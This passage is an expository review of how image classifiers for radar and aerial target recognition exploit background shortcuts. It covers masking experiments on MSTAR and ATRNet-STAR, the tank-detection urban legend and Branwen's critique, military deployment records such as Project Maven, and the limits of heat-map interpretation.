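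Around the same time, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone and reached more than 40 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing used heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM and found that a network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. By 2020, the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* listed the problem among MSTAR's known deficiencies. It adds that many researchers crop away part of the ground, leaving images 64 to 128 pixels wide, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

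In 2021, Belloni and colleagues took a network already trained on whole MSTAR images and, unlike Zhou, blacked out parts of the test images only. They used outlines computed from three-dimensional models of the vehicles to determine which pixels counted as target, shadow or clutter.

| Visible in the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
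| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered the network's average accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely between vehicle types. With only the vehicle visible, the network recognised 99 percent of the anti-aircraft guns but 6 percent of the BTR-70 armoured carriers. With only the clutter visible, it recognised none of the bulldozers but 70 percent of the BTR-70s, which Belloni and colleagues attribute to matching ground in the training and test images.

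Replacing pixels with black can itself affect the result. A shadow is already dark, so blacking it out changes the image less, which may be why this did the least damage. But the training images had no black surrounds, so part of the fall from 98 to 33 percent may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of useful clutter.

With only the clutter visible, the network classified 97 percent of the truck images correctly, but this may not mean that it recognised the ground. Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose the truck when it is uncertain. A network that always answered "truck" would score 100 percent on the truck images without using the ground.

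Replacing the clutter with real clutter from another place avoids black pixels. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes such a test, using clutter from large MSTAR scenes recorded by the same sensor. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent when the test images had different clutter. A network that ignored the ground should have lost very little accuracy, apart from errors caused by imperfect pasting.

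### Training without the vehicle

Shaya's preprint, which has a single author, examines whether the problem persists with newer data and networks. The main network is ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network pretrained on photographs. Each result is an average over three random seeds. Shaya trained separate networks on four kinds of input:

- the whole image
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero
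- the target only, with everything outside the square set to zero
- the mask position only, a map of where the square lies, with no radar image at all

The test images had the same masking as the training images, so black areas were not new to the classifier. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given experiment, so it could not indicate the vehicle's size.

The network classified 99.1 percent of whole MSTAR images correctly. It still classified 73.3 percent correctly when a central square of 96 by 96 pixels was blanked out, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide that makes up 44 percent of the image. With a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels blanked out, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9 percent, so the information does not lie only in the ground right beside the vehicle. The shadow is also unlikely to be the main cue, because the larger square should hide much more of it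 than the smaller one.

A small network with no pretraining gave similar results. It reached 80.6 percent accuracy on whole images and 61.8 percent with the 96-pixel square blanked out. When only a frame of 8 pixels remained, it reached 39.9 percent, still four times the chance level.

The networks probably achieved these scores using something other than overall brightness, such as the texture of the ground or individual bright spots in it. Shaya converted the MSTAR images to a logarithmic scale and stretched the contrast of each one using only its visible pixels. If one class stood on ground that was simply twice as bright, this would remove most of the difference.

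### A collection with more varied ground

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR as a harder successor to MSTAR, which they criticised for its single kind of grass scene and for the false link between vehicle and ground. A drone with two radar antennas recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. The images cover a city, a factory site, sandstone, woodland and bare soil, although only 11 of the types appear in the last two. The team placed the vehicles off-centre in the images to make the task more realistic.

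The collection's reported size is 194,324 images. Shaya points out that this figure counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and uses the 97,375 images from one of them.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
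| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On the standard split, the networks correctly classified 63.3 percent of the images from which Shaya had removed the vehicle, which is 25 times chance, compared with seven times for MSTAR. Liu and colleagues mention that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often, which is probably why more varied scenes did not remove the background cue. A vehicle that stands beside the same wall in hundreds of images is as easy to identify by its surroundings as a tank on its own patch of grass.

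The black square follows the vehicle, so when vehicles are off-centre, the square's position could help to identify them. For example, if vans tended to be towards the left of the image, a square on the left would suggest a van. The mask-position control measures this effect by giving networks only the map of visible pixels. These networks reached 5.2 percent, which is above chance but far below 63.3. MSTAR needs no such control because its vehicles are all in the centre.

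However, the square does not cleanly separate the vehicle from the ground. For ATRNet-STAR it is 80 pixels wide, or roughly 10 to 12 metres if the pixel spacing is close to the radar's resolution. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a bus 3 metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long, and much of it would fall outside the square. Some of the 63.3 percent may therefore come from the vehicle's shadow.

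Conversely, the target-only images contain mostly nearby ground and shadow. A typical box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the square's area, so the 87.3 percent is not a score for the vehicle alone.

### A cue that is available and a cue that is used

A background-only score shows that the background contains information about the vehicle's class and that a network can extract it. It does not show that a network uses this information when the vehicle is also visible. A network trained on empty ground has nothing else to learn from, but the same network trained on whole images may learn the vehicle and ignore the ground.

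Shaya's three figures for MSTAR are consistent both with a network that ignores the surrounding ground and with one that often relies on it. The target-only networks reached 98.5 percent, so a network that ignored the ground could score nearly as high as the 99.1 percent reached on whole images. A network that often relied on the ground could also reach 99.1 percent, since the ground at 15 degrees resembles the ground at 17 degrees.

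To test whether a network uses the clutter, researchers train it on whole images and then change its input. Experiments of this kind by Belloni and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues indicate that networks trained on MSTAR used the clutter. But they used different networks from Shaya's, and Shaya did not run this kind of test on ATRNet-STAR. On that dataset, networks did 3.5 points better with whole images than with target-only images, which suggests that they gained something from outside the square. This could be clutter or shadow.

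The standard split of ATRNet-STAR is a separate reason to doubt the size of the background-only score. It randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and 30 percent to testing. In the city, the drone recorded vehicles from directions only about 5 degrees apart, so a test image may show a vehicle from almost the same direction as a training image. Shaya calls such images near-duplicates and avoids new random splits because of them, but the standard split is itself random.

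The same view of a vehicle and its patch of ground also appears in four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received waves vibrate. If each image has a 70 percent chance of going into the training set, the chance that a test image's three counterparts are all left out is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Shaya used only 28,800 images for training, but about 65 percent of the test images would still have at least one counterpart among them.

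The four images differ because polarisation changes how brightly surfaces appear. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt trained on one polarisation correctly classified 83 percent of images in the others. The background-only networks may therefore have recognised particular patches of ground from nearly identical training images. Keeping all images of a patch in either the training set or the test set would probably lower their score, and might also lower the whole-image score of 90.8 percent.

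### When the scene changes

The official scene-change test offers better evidence. Its 19,584 training images come from the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and its 77,791 test images come from the city, the factory and the woodland. No scene appears in both sets, so no test image has a near-duplicate in the training set.

Background-only accuracy was 75.6 percent on held-back images from the training scenes but 6.9 percent in the new scenes. The mask position alone gave 5.2 percent, so the ground cue was an artifact that added almost nothing in the new scenes.

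The accuracy of networks trained on whole images fell from 96.8 percent in the training scenes to 22.8 percent in the new ones. Target-only networks reached 30.8 percent in the new scenes and did better in all three. This 8-point gap is evidence that the whole-image networks had used the area outside the square, because removing it should have made little difference if they had ignored it.

Unfamiliar buildings and trees may have misled the networks during the test, or the networks may have reduced their training loss so quickly by using the ground that they learned less about the vehicles, as happened with simple cues in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. Blanking out the surroundings in the test images for a network already trained on whole images would help to distinguish these explanations. If the surroundings misled the network only during the test, its accuracy should rise towards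 30.8 percent.

Even so, the surroundings account for only a small part of the failure. Whole-image accuracy fell by 74 points and target-only accuracy by 64. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and roadside trees can hide part of a vehicle or overlay it with their own echoes, and some of this interference falls inside the square. The directions of view are a less likely cause. The sandstone images are 30 degrees apart, which means that many city images show vehicles from directions missing in training. But the factory images are also 30 degrees apart, and target-only accuracy was hardly better there (32.5 percent) than in the city (30.2 percent).

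In the official results from Liu and colleagues, the best network using only image brightness reached 33.6 percent in the new scenes. It was also trained to outline the vehicle. Shaya's target-only networks came close to this result with no change to their design, although they needed the vehicle's location.

It is less clear whether ground harms recognition within a single collection. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) trained two standard networks on MSTAR images with only the central 40, 64 or 88 pixels visible, and on the full 128. Accuracy was highest for the vehicle alone and fell as more ground appeared. But Shaya's ConvNeXt did slightly better on whole MSTAR images than on target-only ones, so the effect may depend on the network or its training.

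### A network pretrained on radar images

A network pretrained on photographs might use the ground because it has never learned what vehicles look like in radar images. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network on 186,600 radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects from 14 collections. They removed parts of each image and trained the network to predict edges in the missing parts from what remained. This training requires no labels, and other researchers can then fine-tune the network on labelled images for their own task.

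Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X and repeated the controls.

| Test | Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR | Background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard split | Whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard split | Background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |
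| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Background only | 6.0% | 6.9% |

With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt in familiar conditions, with every seed. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The figures support only the narrower claim that it can extract more from the background when it has nothing else. The effect of the scene change roughly indicates how much each network uses the background in whole images. Removing that change raised accuracy by 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 points for ConvNeXt, a small difference for experiments with three seeds.

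Shaya suggests that predicting missing parts of radar images teaches a network to model terrain, but did not test this. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of radar pretraining anyway, because SARATR-X has a different design from ConvNeXt and its developers started with weights learned from photographs before training it on radar images. Shaya also had to enlarge the images from 128 to 224 pixels to fit SARATR-X.

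The MSTAR comparison has another weakness because MSTAR was one of the 14 pretraining collections, so SARATR-X had probably already processed the test images, including the ground in them, though without their labels. ATRNet-STAR was not among the 14, so the 4.2-point difference there does not have this problem.

Neither network performed well on the new scenes. It is unclear which was better, since Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of their own ConvNeXt on the same test, at 19.5 against 16.5 percent.

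### Angles missing from the training set

The depression angle can change as well as the ground. In another experiment, Shaya trained ConvNeXt on whole ATRNet-STAR images from one, two or three of the four depression angles and tested it on images from the remaining angles. Every network received 230 images per vehicle type, including validation images, so adding an angle increased the variety of the data but not the amount.

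Average accuracy fell from 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away to 39 percent at 30 degrees away and 26 percent at 45 degrees away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent when tested at that same angle. The ground may still have helped at the angles left out of training, because the same scenes appear at all four angles.

The results for a single training angle show how much the averages conceal.

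| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

A gap of 15 degrees harms performance far less between 30 and 45 degrees than between 45 and 60. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflecting parts change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this either. The geometry supports this for layover but contradicts it for shadows. The shadow of a van 2 metres high shrinks from 7.5 metres at 15 degrees to 3.5 at 30, 2.0 at 45 and 1.2 at 60, so it changes most at shallow angles.

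Layover occurs because the top of a vehicle is closer to the radar than its base. The radar places echoes by distance, so in an image projected onto flat ground the roof appears shifted towards the radar by about h × tan δ. For the same van, the shift grows from 0.5 metres at 15 degrees to 1.2, 2.0 and then 3.5 metres at 60 degrees. The last increase is the largest, so layover is the more likely explanation for the difficulty at 60 degrees.

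More training angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. With a gap of 15 degrees, average accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy. Networks trained at 30 degrees reached 71.0 percent when tested at 45, but networks that split their images between 15 and 30 degrees reached 63.9, because they had half as many images from the more useful angle.

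A larger training set helps more when the gap between training and test angles is small. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on all 24,361 images from 15 degrees, almost three times as many as Shaya used. It reached 63.2 percent at 30 degrees and 45.1 percent at 45, compared with Shaya's 54.6 and 41.0. At 60 degrees it reached 21.3 percent, no better than Shaya's 22.4. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the amount of data may not explain all of the differences.

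The radar's viewing direction matters at least as much. When Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on images taken from one sixth of a full circle around the vehicle and tested them on images from the rest, accuracy ranged from 15 to 29 percent. Changing the radar's frequency band reduced accuracy much less, and ConvNeXt still classified 88 percent of the images correctly.

### A library with a few vehicles missing

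Military recognition systems compare new images with a library of known vehicles, which may lack images of a few vehicles at a particular angle. To imitate such gaps, Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and on another 10 types at only one of them, then tested the networks at the angle missing for those 10. Shaya repeated this with a different 10 types each time until each of the 40 types had been left out once.

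| Only angle for the missing types, then test angle | Accuracy when no type is known at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when 30 others are known there | Accuracy on the 30 known types | Images of missing types assigned to the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, then 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15°, then 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15°, then 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

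The missing types had the same number of training images at the same single angle in both cases. Only the data for the other types changed, but accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent at the largest gap. For one group of 10 types, it fell as low as 2.7 percent. The networks assigned 89.5 percent of the images of missing types to one of the 30 known types, while random guessing among all 40 types would have assigned 75 percent.

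The training loss offers a plausible explanation. Every training image at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 known types, so a network could reduce its loss by learning that a steep view rules out the other 10. In the training set, depression angle helped predict vehicle type only because of which vehicles the library included at each angle. The effect was small at a gap of 15 degrees because the two angles look more alike, and a vehicle missing at one angle still resembles its training images from the other.

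Like the rules that had to classify vehicle G as a car or a truck, the networks could not output "unknown". Shaya describes their errors on the missing types as confident identifications, but reports only the predicted classes, not the probabilities. Testing such a network at 60 degrees using only vehicles that the library contained at that angle would give an accuracy of about 69 percent, but would leave out the vehicles that it almost always gets wrong.

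## The tank story and the record of military recognition systems

A well-known story about neural networks describes much the same fault as the radar experiments, but with photographs and weather. In a common version, the US Army takes 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. Researchers train a network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries the network on new photographs, where it does no better than guessing. Someone notices that all the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days.

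The events in the tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen collected several decades of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no first-hand source for any of them. The story is still a plausible example of a classifier passing its test by using a shortcut, like the rule that relied on gravel.

### Versions that contradict each other

The table compares six of these retellings. They come from an article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a web page by Neil Fraser, an essay by N. Katherine Hayles, a statistics book by Gordon Rugg, a recorded interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and an introduction to AI by Blay Whitby.

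| Version | Photographs | What the network learned | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | the same woods with and without tanks | sunny days meant tanks | more pictures from the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | trees with and without hidden tanks | cloudy days meant tanks | new pictures ordered by the Pentagon |
| Hayles, 2006 | real tanks and plywood cutouts | clouds | pictures of both in one landscape |
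| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine or grey winter steppe | a failed demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | forest with and without camouflaged tanks | one roll of film was darker | inspection a few hours later |
| Whitby, 2012 | an army range, with tanks only in the morning | the angle of the shadows | a "tank" answer for a completely hidden tank |

The setting also changes. The Dreyfus brothers place the story in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s, and Fraser places it in the 1980s. A 2002 lecture at Rice University sets it in the 1991 Gulf War and adds unmanned tanks that do nothing in sunshine and fire wildly in haze. Chris Brew recalls hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

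Branwen also points out that the versions describe different faults. In some, the network already fails on held-back photographs from the original collection. That would be a sign of overfitting, in which a rule memorises its training examples, whereas a rule based on the weather would have worked on those photographs too.

The Dreyfus brothers' article is the oldest printed version in the collection, and it introduces the story as a "legend". Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that a book by Hubert Dreyfus, from the same year as the article, repeats the story almost word for word but doesn't call it a legend. Neither text cites a source. According to Branwen, later writers either cite a recent retelling such as Dreyfus's or admit that the story may be apocryphal.

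Minsky's version sounds more like a memory, because he tells it alongside a case he was involved in. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky saw that the notes in one corner of the page differed between the two sets, and his friend confirmed that the perceptron had used them. But Minsky gives no names or date for the tank story, and says only that it happened at an American research institution.

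### A question at a conference

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on image processing in the 1960s, claimed in 2013 to be the source of the story. He recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier at which someone presented a "random net" trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

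If Fredkin's memory is right, the pictures contained a misleading cue. But as with the background-only scores for radar images, this does not show that the network used it. He did not claim that anyone later tested his suggestion.

Branwen proposes that he was responding to work by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), Kanal and Randall applied a two-level classifier to detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. The first level made many small decisions about local areas of the image, and later decisions combined them. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well on tanks, and that the Army agency paying for the project then classified the final reports. Neither he nor the 1964 paper mentioned a failure.

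A simple brightness error is unlikely because the system preprocessed its images with a Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. One common form adds up the four nearest neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. For a pixel of 5 with neighbours of 5, 5, 5 and 9, the result is 24 − 20 = 4. If the whole photograph is brighter by 3, the result is 36 − 32, which is still 4. Kanal's team wrote in a 1962 report that the operation removes the absolute brightness scale.

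It does not remove every difference between a sunny and a cloudy day, because the edges of shadows remain. But Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have been taken at low altitude and in similar lighting. There is therefore no evidence that this project had the fault in the story, and some evidence that it did not.

The link between Fredkin's question and this project is less certain. Fredkin remembered a trained random net, whereas Kanal wrote that his team had set the weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Branwen doubts that the story came from another Army project, partly because its reports should have been found by now. But a declassified report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists experiments on tanks against backgrounds and an "adaptive learning program". The report may belong to the same line of research, or Fredkin may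 have heard about a different project.

Kaufman originally gave three reasons to doubt the story: early tellers call it a legend, it flatters listeners by making experts look foolish, and no participant has come forward. The last reason is weak if the Army classified the work. Still, the story has no witness, date or document, so it is not evidence about how networks behave.

### Branwen's case against the story

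Branwen also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake. Programs often standardise the pixels of an image before training, which can remove differences in overall brightness. Many also use augmentation, training on altered copies of each image, such as brighter, darker, cropped or mirrored ones. If a tank photograph appears in the training set at many brightness levels, always labelled "tank", brightness becomes a poor guide to the label.

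The network's design and pretraining also make a brightness rule less likely. Convolutional networks detect edges and small shapes, and engineers rarely train them from scratch on a few hundred photographs. They usually start with a network pretrained on a large collection with many classes, photographers and cameras, where no single shortcut is enough to tell the classes apart. They then adjust it to the new task, often without changing its early layers. A network that already detects edges and curves is unlikely to discard those detectors and measure only average brightness.

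If it did, ordinary checks would probably expose the fault. A program can colour the parts of an image that most influence the output, and for a brightness rule these would be spread across the picture. Military users would also want to know where the tank is, which a rule based on overall brightness cannot determine. Branwen cites a 2017 demonstration in which hiding a tank's treads in a photograph changed a standard network's output, while hiding the sky had little effect.

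These are good arguments against the exact failure in the story, although standardising the photographs helps only if the program does it separately for each one. Suppose sunny photographs have an average pixel value of 180 and cloudy ones 120. Subtracting each photograph's own average makes both averages zero, but subtracting the average of the whole collection, as is common for photographs, leaves them 60 apart.

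Branwen also argues more broadly that dataset bias (artifacts in the data) is real but overstated. Engineers routinely use image networks outside the conditions they were trained in, with considerable success. If the problem were both common and serious, critics should be able to cite many deployed systems that it had made useless, without resorting to a 50-year-old fiction.

Branwen's main evidence includes a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained a pre-deep-learning method to recognise cars in one photograph collection and tested it on another. Its score fell from 57 to 36 percent, a large loss but far from total failure. According to Branwen, later studies with neural networks generally found smaller losses, and networks that did better on familiar images usually also did better on new ones. Errors made in use can also supply new training examples, so the problem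 partly corrects itself.

Branwen accepts that shortcuts happen and lists real examples to tell in place of the legend. In a fish-recognition contest, networks could predict the species from the boat in the photographs, and they failed on the contest's validation images. Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier detected air bubbles instead of insects. In an older case, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks during the Second World War, using its own tanks for practice. In battle, the dogs ran towards Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the smell of the fuel. Branwen gives this as only one of several reasons why the programme failed.

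Branwen thinks a badly chosen goal is more dangerous than badly chosen data, because collecting more examples does not fix it. The tank story may even make people complacent by leading them to see networks as toys whose failures are funny and easy to explain.

### What the radar results change

The radar experiments contradict part of this case. Shaya's main network still recognised most MSTAR classes by the ground, despite pretraining and brightness correction. These safeguards work against a rule based on average brightness, but a network can still identify a particular patch of grass by its edges and texture.

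Branwen's argument from variety also assumes that the images come from many people and places. People who photograph cars for websites may contribute to such a collection without knowing it, but a radar team has to borrow vehicles, park them and fly over them, and can rarely afford to move them. Dataset bias is therefore likely to be worse for military vehicles than for the everyday photographs Branwen mainly had in mind.

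Other parts of Branwen's argument still hold. The ground accounted for only a small part of the networks' failure in new scenes. Simple controls also revealed the problem, as Branwen would expect. Most importantly, the experiments used public collections, so they don't provide the examples of deployed systems that Branwen asks for. Those examples have to come from the record of military use.

### A missile detector in the wrong conditions

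The clearest public example is a trial the US Air Force described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

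Simpson's remark about confidence has two possible meanings. If the program gave its answers an average probability of 90 percent, about 90 in every 100 should have been right, but only 25 were. If it instead reported high confidence in 90 of every 100 answers, at least 65 of those 90 were wrong. Either way, users could not tell from its confidence that it was working outside the conditions of its training.

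The trial does not show what caused the errors, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. A steeper angle alone can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for vehicles in the ATRNet-STAR radar images. Nothing in Simpson's description suggests that the program had learned the background. The target is also uncertain, since HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls it a surface-to-air missile. The figures come from an official's remarks, without the number of images or the accuracy expected from guessing.

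Simpson blamed the choice of training data. Defense One quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who attributes such failures to too many images of one kind and too few from other viewpoints, distances or conditions. A driverless-car company can record more streets, but the Air Force can't easily photograph another country's missiles from every side. Developers therefore increasingly use artificial images, which may introduce artifacts of their own.

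### Project Maven

More is known about Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but later used it, with a contractor's help, to detect people and vehicles. During one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom no human observer had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

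Software with that error rate may still have learned something about how to recognize vehicles. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pieces of video contain a vehicle. A detector that finds 9 of them and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 990 makes about 10 false detections. It has missed only one vehicle, but more than half of its detections are wrong, so users would still have to check every one.

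The war in Ukraine brought a change of conditions much like the one in the tank story. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American teams gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. This supports Branwen's point that failures can supply the data to correct them, if someone notices the failures. It is harder to say what the retrained software had learned, because the tanks shared a road and a formation as well as a shape.

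By May 2022, according to Kraus, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day, though this count doesn't measure accuracy. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the corps. If both had the same images, those images contained information that Maven didn't use. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that the technology was improving but still needed much more improvement.

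The Pentagon has since made Maven an official programme and ordered its wider adoption, Air Force Times reports. The accounts from 2026 describe much heavier use, including in the war with Iran, but give no newer accuracy figure. They suggest that recognition on board a drone remains difficult. Manson says this effort "has not been successful", although developers showed that adapted Maven algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She also blames late software, rivalry between agencies and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone, so the setback does not reflect recognition problems alone. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets.

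Policy papers add useful concepts but few measurements. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "transfer-context bias" for errors caused by a mismatch between training and use, such as taking a tool trained on rural data into a city. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeated tuning for one region can make a system worse in others, even if its original training covered them. As an example scenario, they describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

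People can end up retelling such scenarios as real events. One popular anecdote describes a network that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves. Branwen traces it to a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice the fault.

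## Why the learned rule is hard to read

Printing out every number in a network's rule does little to show an engineer whether the network relies on the weather or the grass, for three reasons. The numbers interact, correlated inputs allow several explanations of what the rule depends on, and the features inside the network may not match any human word.

### Numbers that interact

A linear rule with a thousand weights is long but readable, because each weight always has the same effect. In a network, the effect of one number depends on the others. For example, if a node computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), raising z₁ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the output at 0 when z₂ is 0.2, but raises it from 0 to 0.5 when z₂ is 1.

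Ten such nodes can be on or off in up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own linear formula. The Irvine network for loop signatures had 1,536 hidden nodes, and common networks for radar images have up to tens of millions of parameters. Nobody can follow that many formulas, even though each one is simple.

### Credit that could go to either feature

On roads where the distance between a vehicle's axles is always 0.6 times its length, rules that use length, axle distance or half of each give the same answers. But the statement "The classifier relies on length" is true of only some of these rules.

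Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study how this affects rankings of features by importance. One of their cases is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to split on uses up most of it, and the other gets credit only for what is left. In an idealised model with a correlation of ρ between the two, the favoured feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 5.3 times as much, although the features are equally informative. (Their experiments called for a correction that makes the ratio smaller.)

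Retraining a classifier with another random seed can reverse the order of features in an importance ranking. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves equally informative features tied. The work is a preprint by independent researchers. A computer has checked its proofs, which rules out most errors of logic but doesn't establish that the assumptions fit real training.

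Something similar may have happened with the truck in the MSTAR radar images. Belloni and colleagues slid a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across the test images and recorded how often the network still classified them correctly. Accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret for most tanks, and the cabin and blade for the bulldozer. For the truck, no position of the square reduced accuracy. Perhaps several parts of the truck were each enough to identify it, so the network could still use the others when one was covered. The network may also choose the truck when it is uncertain, which would explain the result too.

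### Features without names

A node deep in a network may respond to an arrangement of bright points that has no name, whereas a person describing a tank can mention its turret and tracks. This problem is worse with radar images than with photographs. Belloni and colleagues point out that an untrained person cannot tell different vehicles apart in radar images, so even a perfect picture of what activates a node might mean nothing to the person looking at it.

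A short decision tree removes only the problem of interacting numbers. For example, a hypothetical tree for rescaled loop signatures might classify a vehicle as a bus if the ninth difference is above 0.4 and the 22nd height is below 0.6. Anyone can apply this rule by hand. But the ninth difference rises and falls with its neighbours, so a tree trained on slightly different vehicles might split on the eighth or tenth instead. The rule also doesn't explain which feature of a bus keeps the 22nd height low. Siebert's silhouette trees had the same limitation, since their splits were simple but none of them showed the role of the vehicles' orientation.

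### Heat maps

Researchers usually try to interpret an image network by identifying which parts of an image mattered, rather than by examining the network's parameters. They give each part an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. One of the best-known attribution methods is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks.

The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the score yᶜ for a class c with respect to every cell of every map, which measures how much the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the Z cells of map k to get a weight for the map, adds up the weighted maps, and replaces negative totals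 with zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has only two maps, one for bright corners, weighted 0.4, and one for a kind of grass, weighted 0.5. At a cell on the vehicle, the maps have values of 5 and 1, which gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. At a cell on the ground, they have values of 0 and 6, which gives 3.0, so the heat map is brighter on the grass. If the weight for grass were −0.5, the ground cell would total −3.0 and appear blank, even though the grass would be strong evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values on purpose, because such areas usually belong to other classes.

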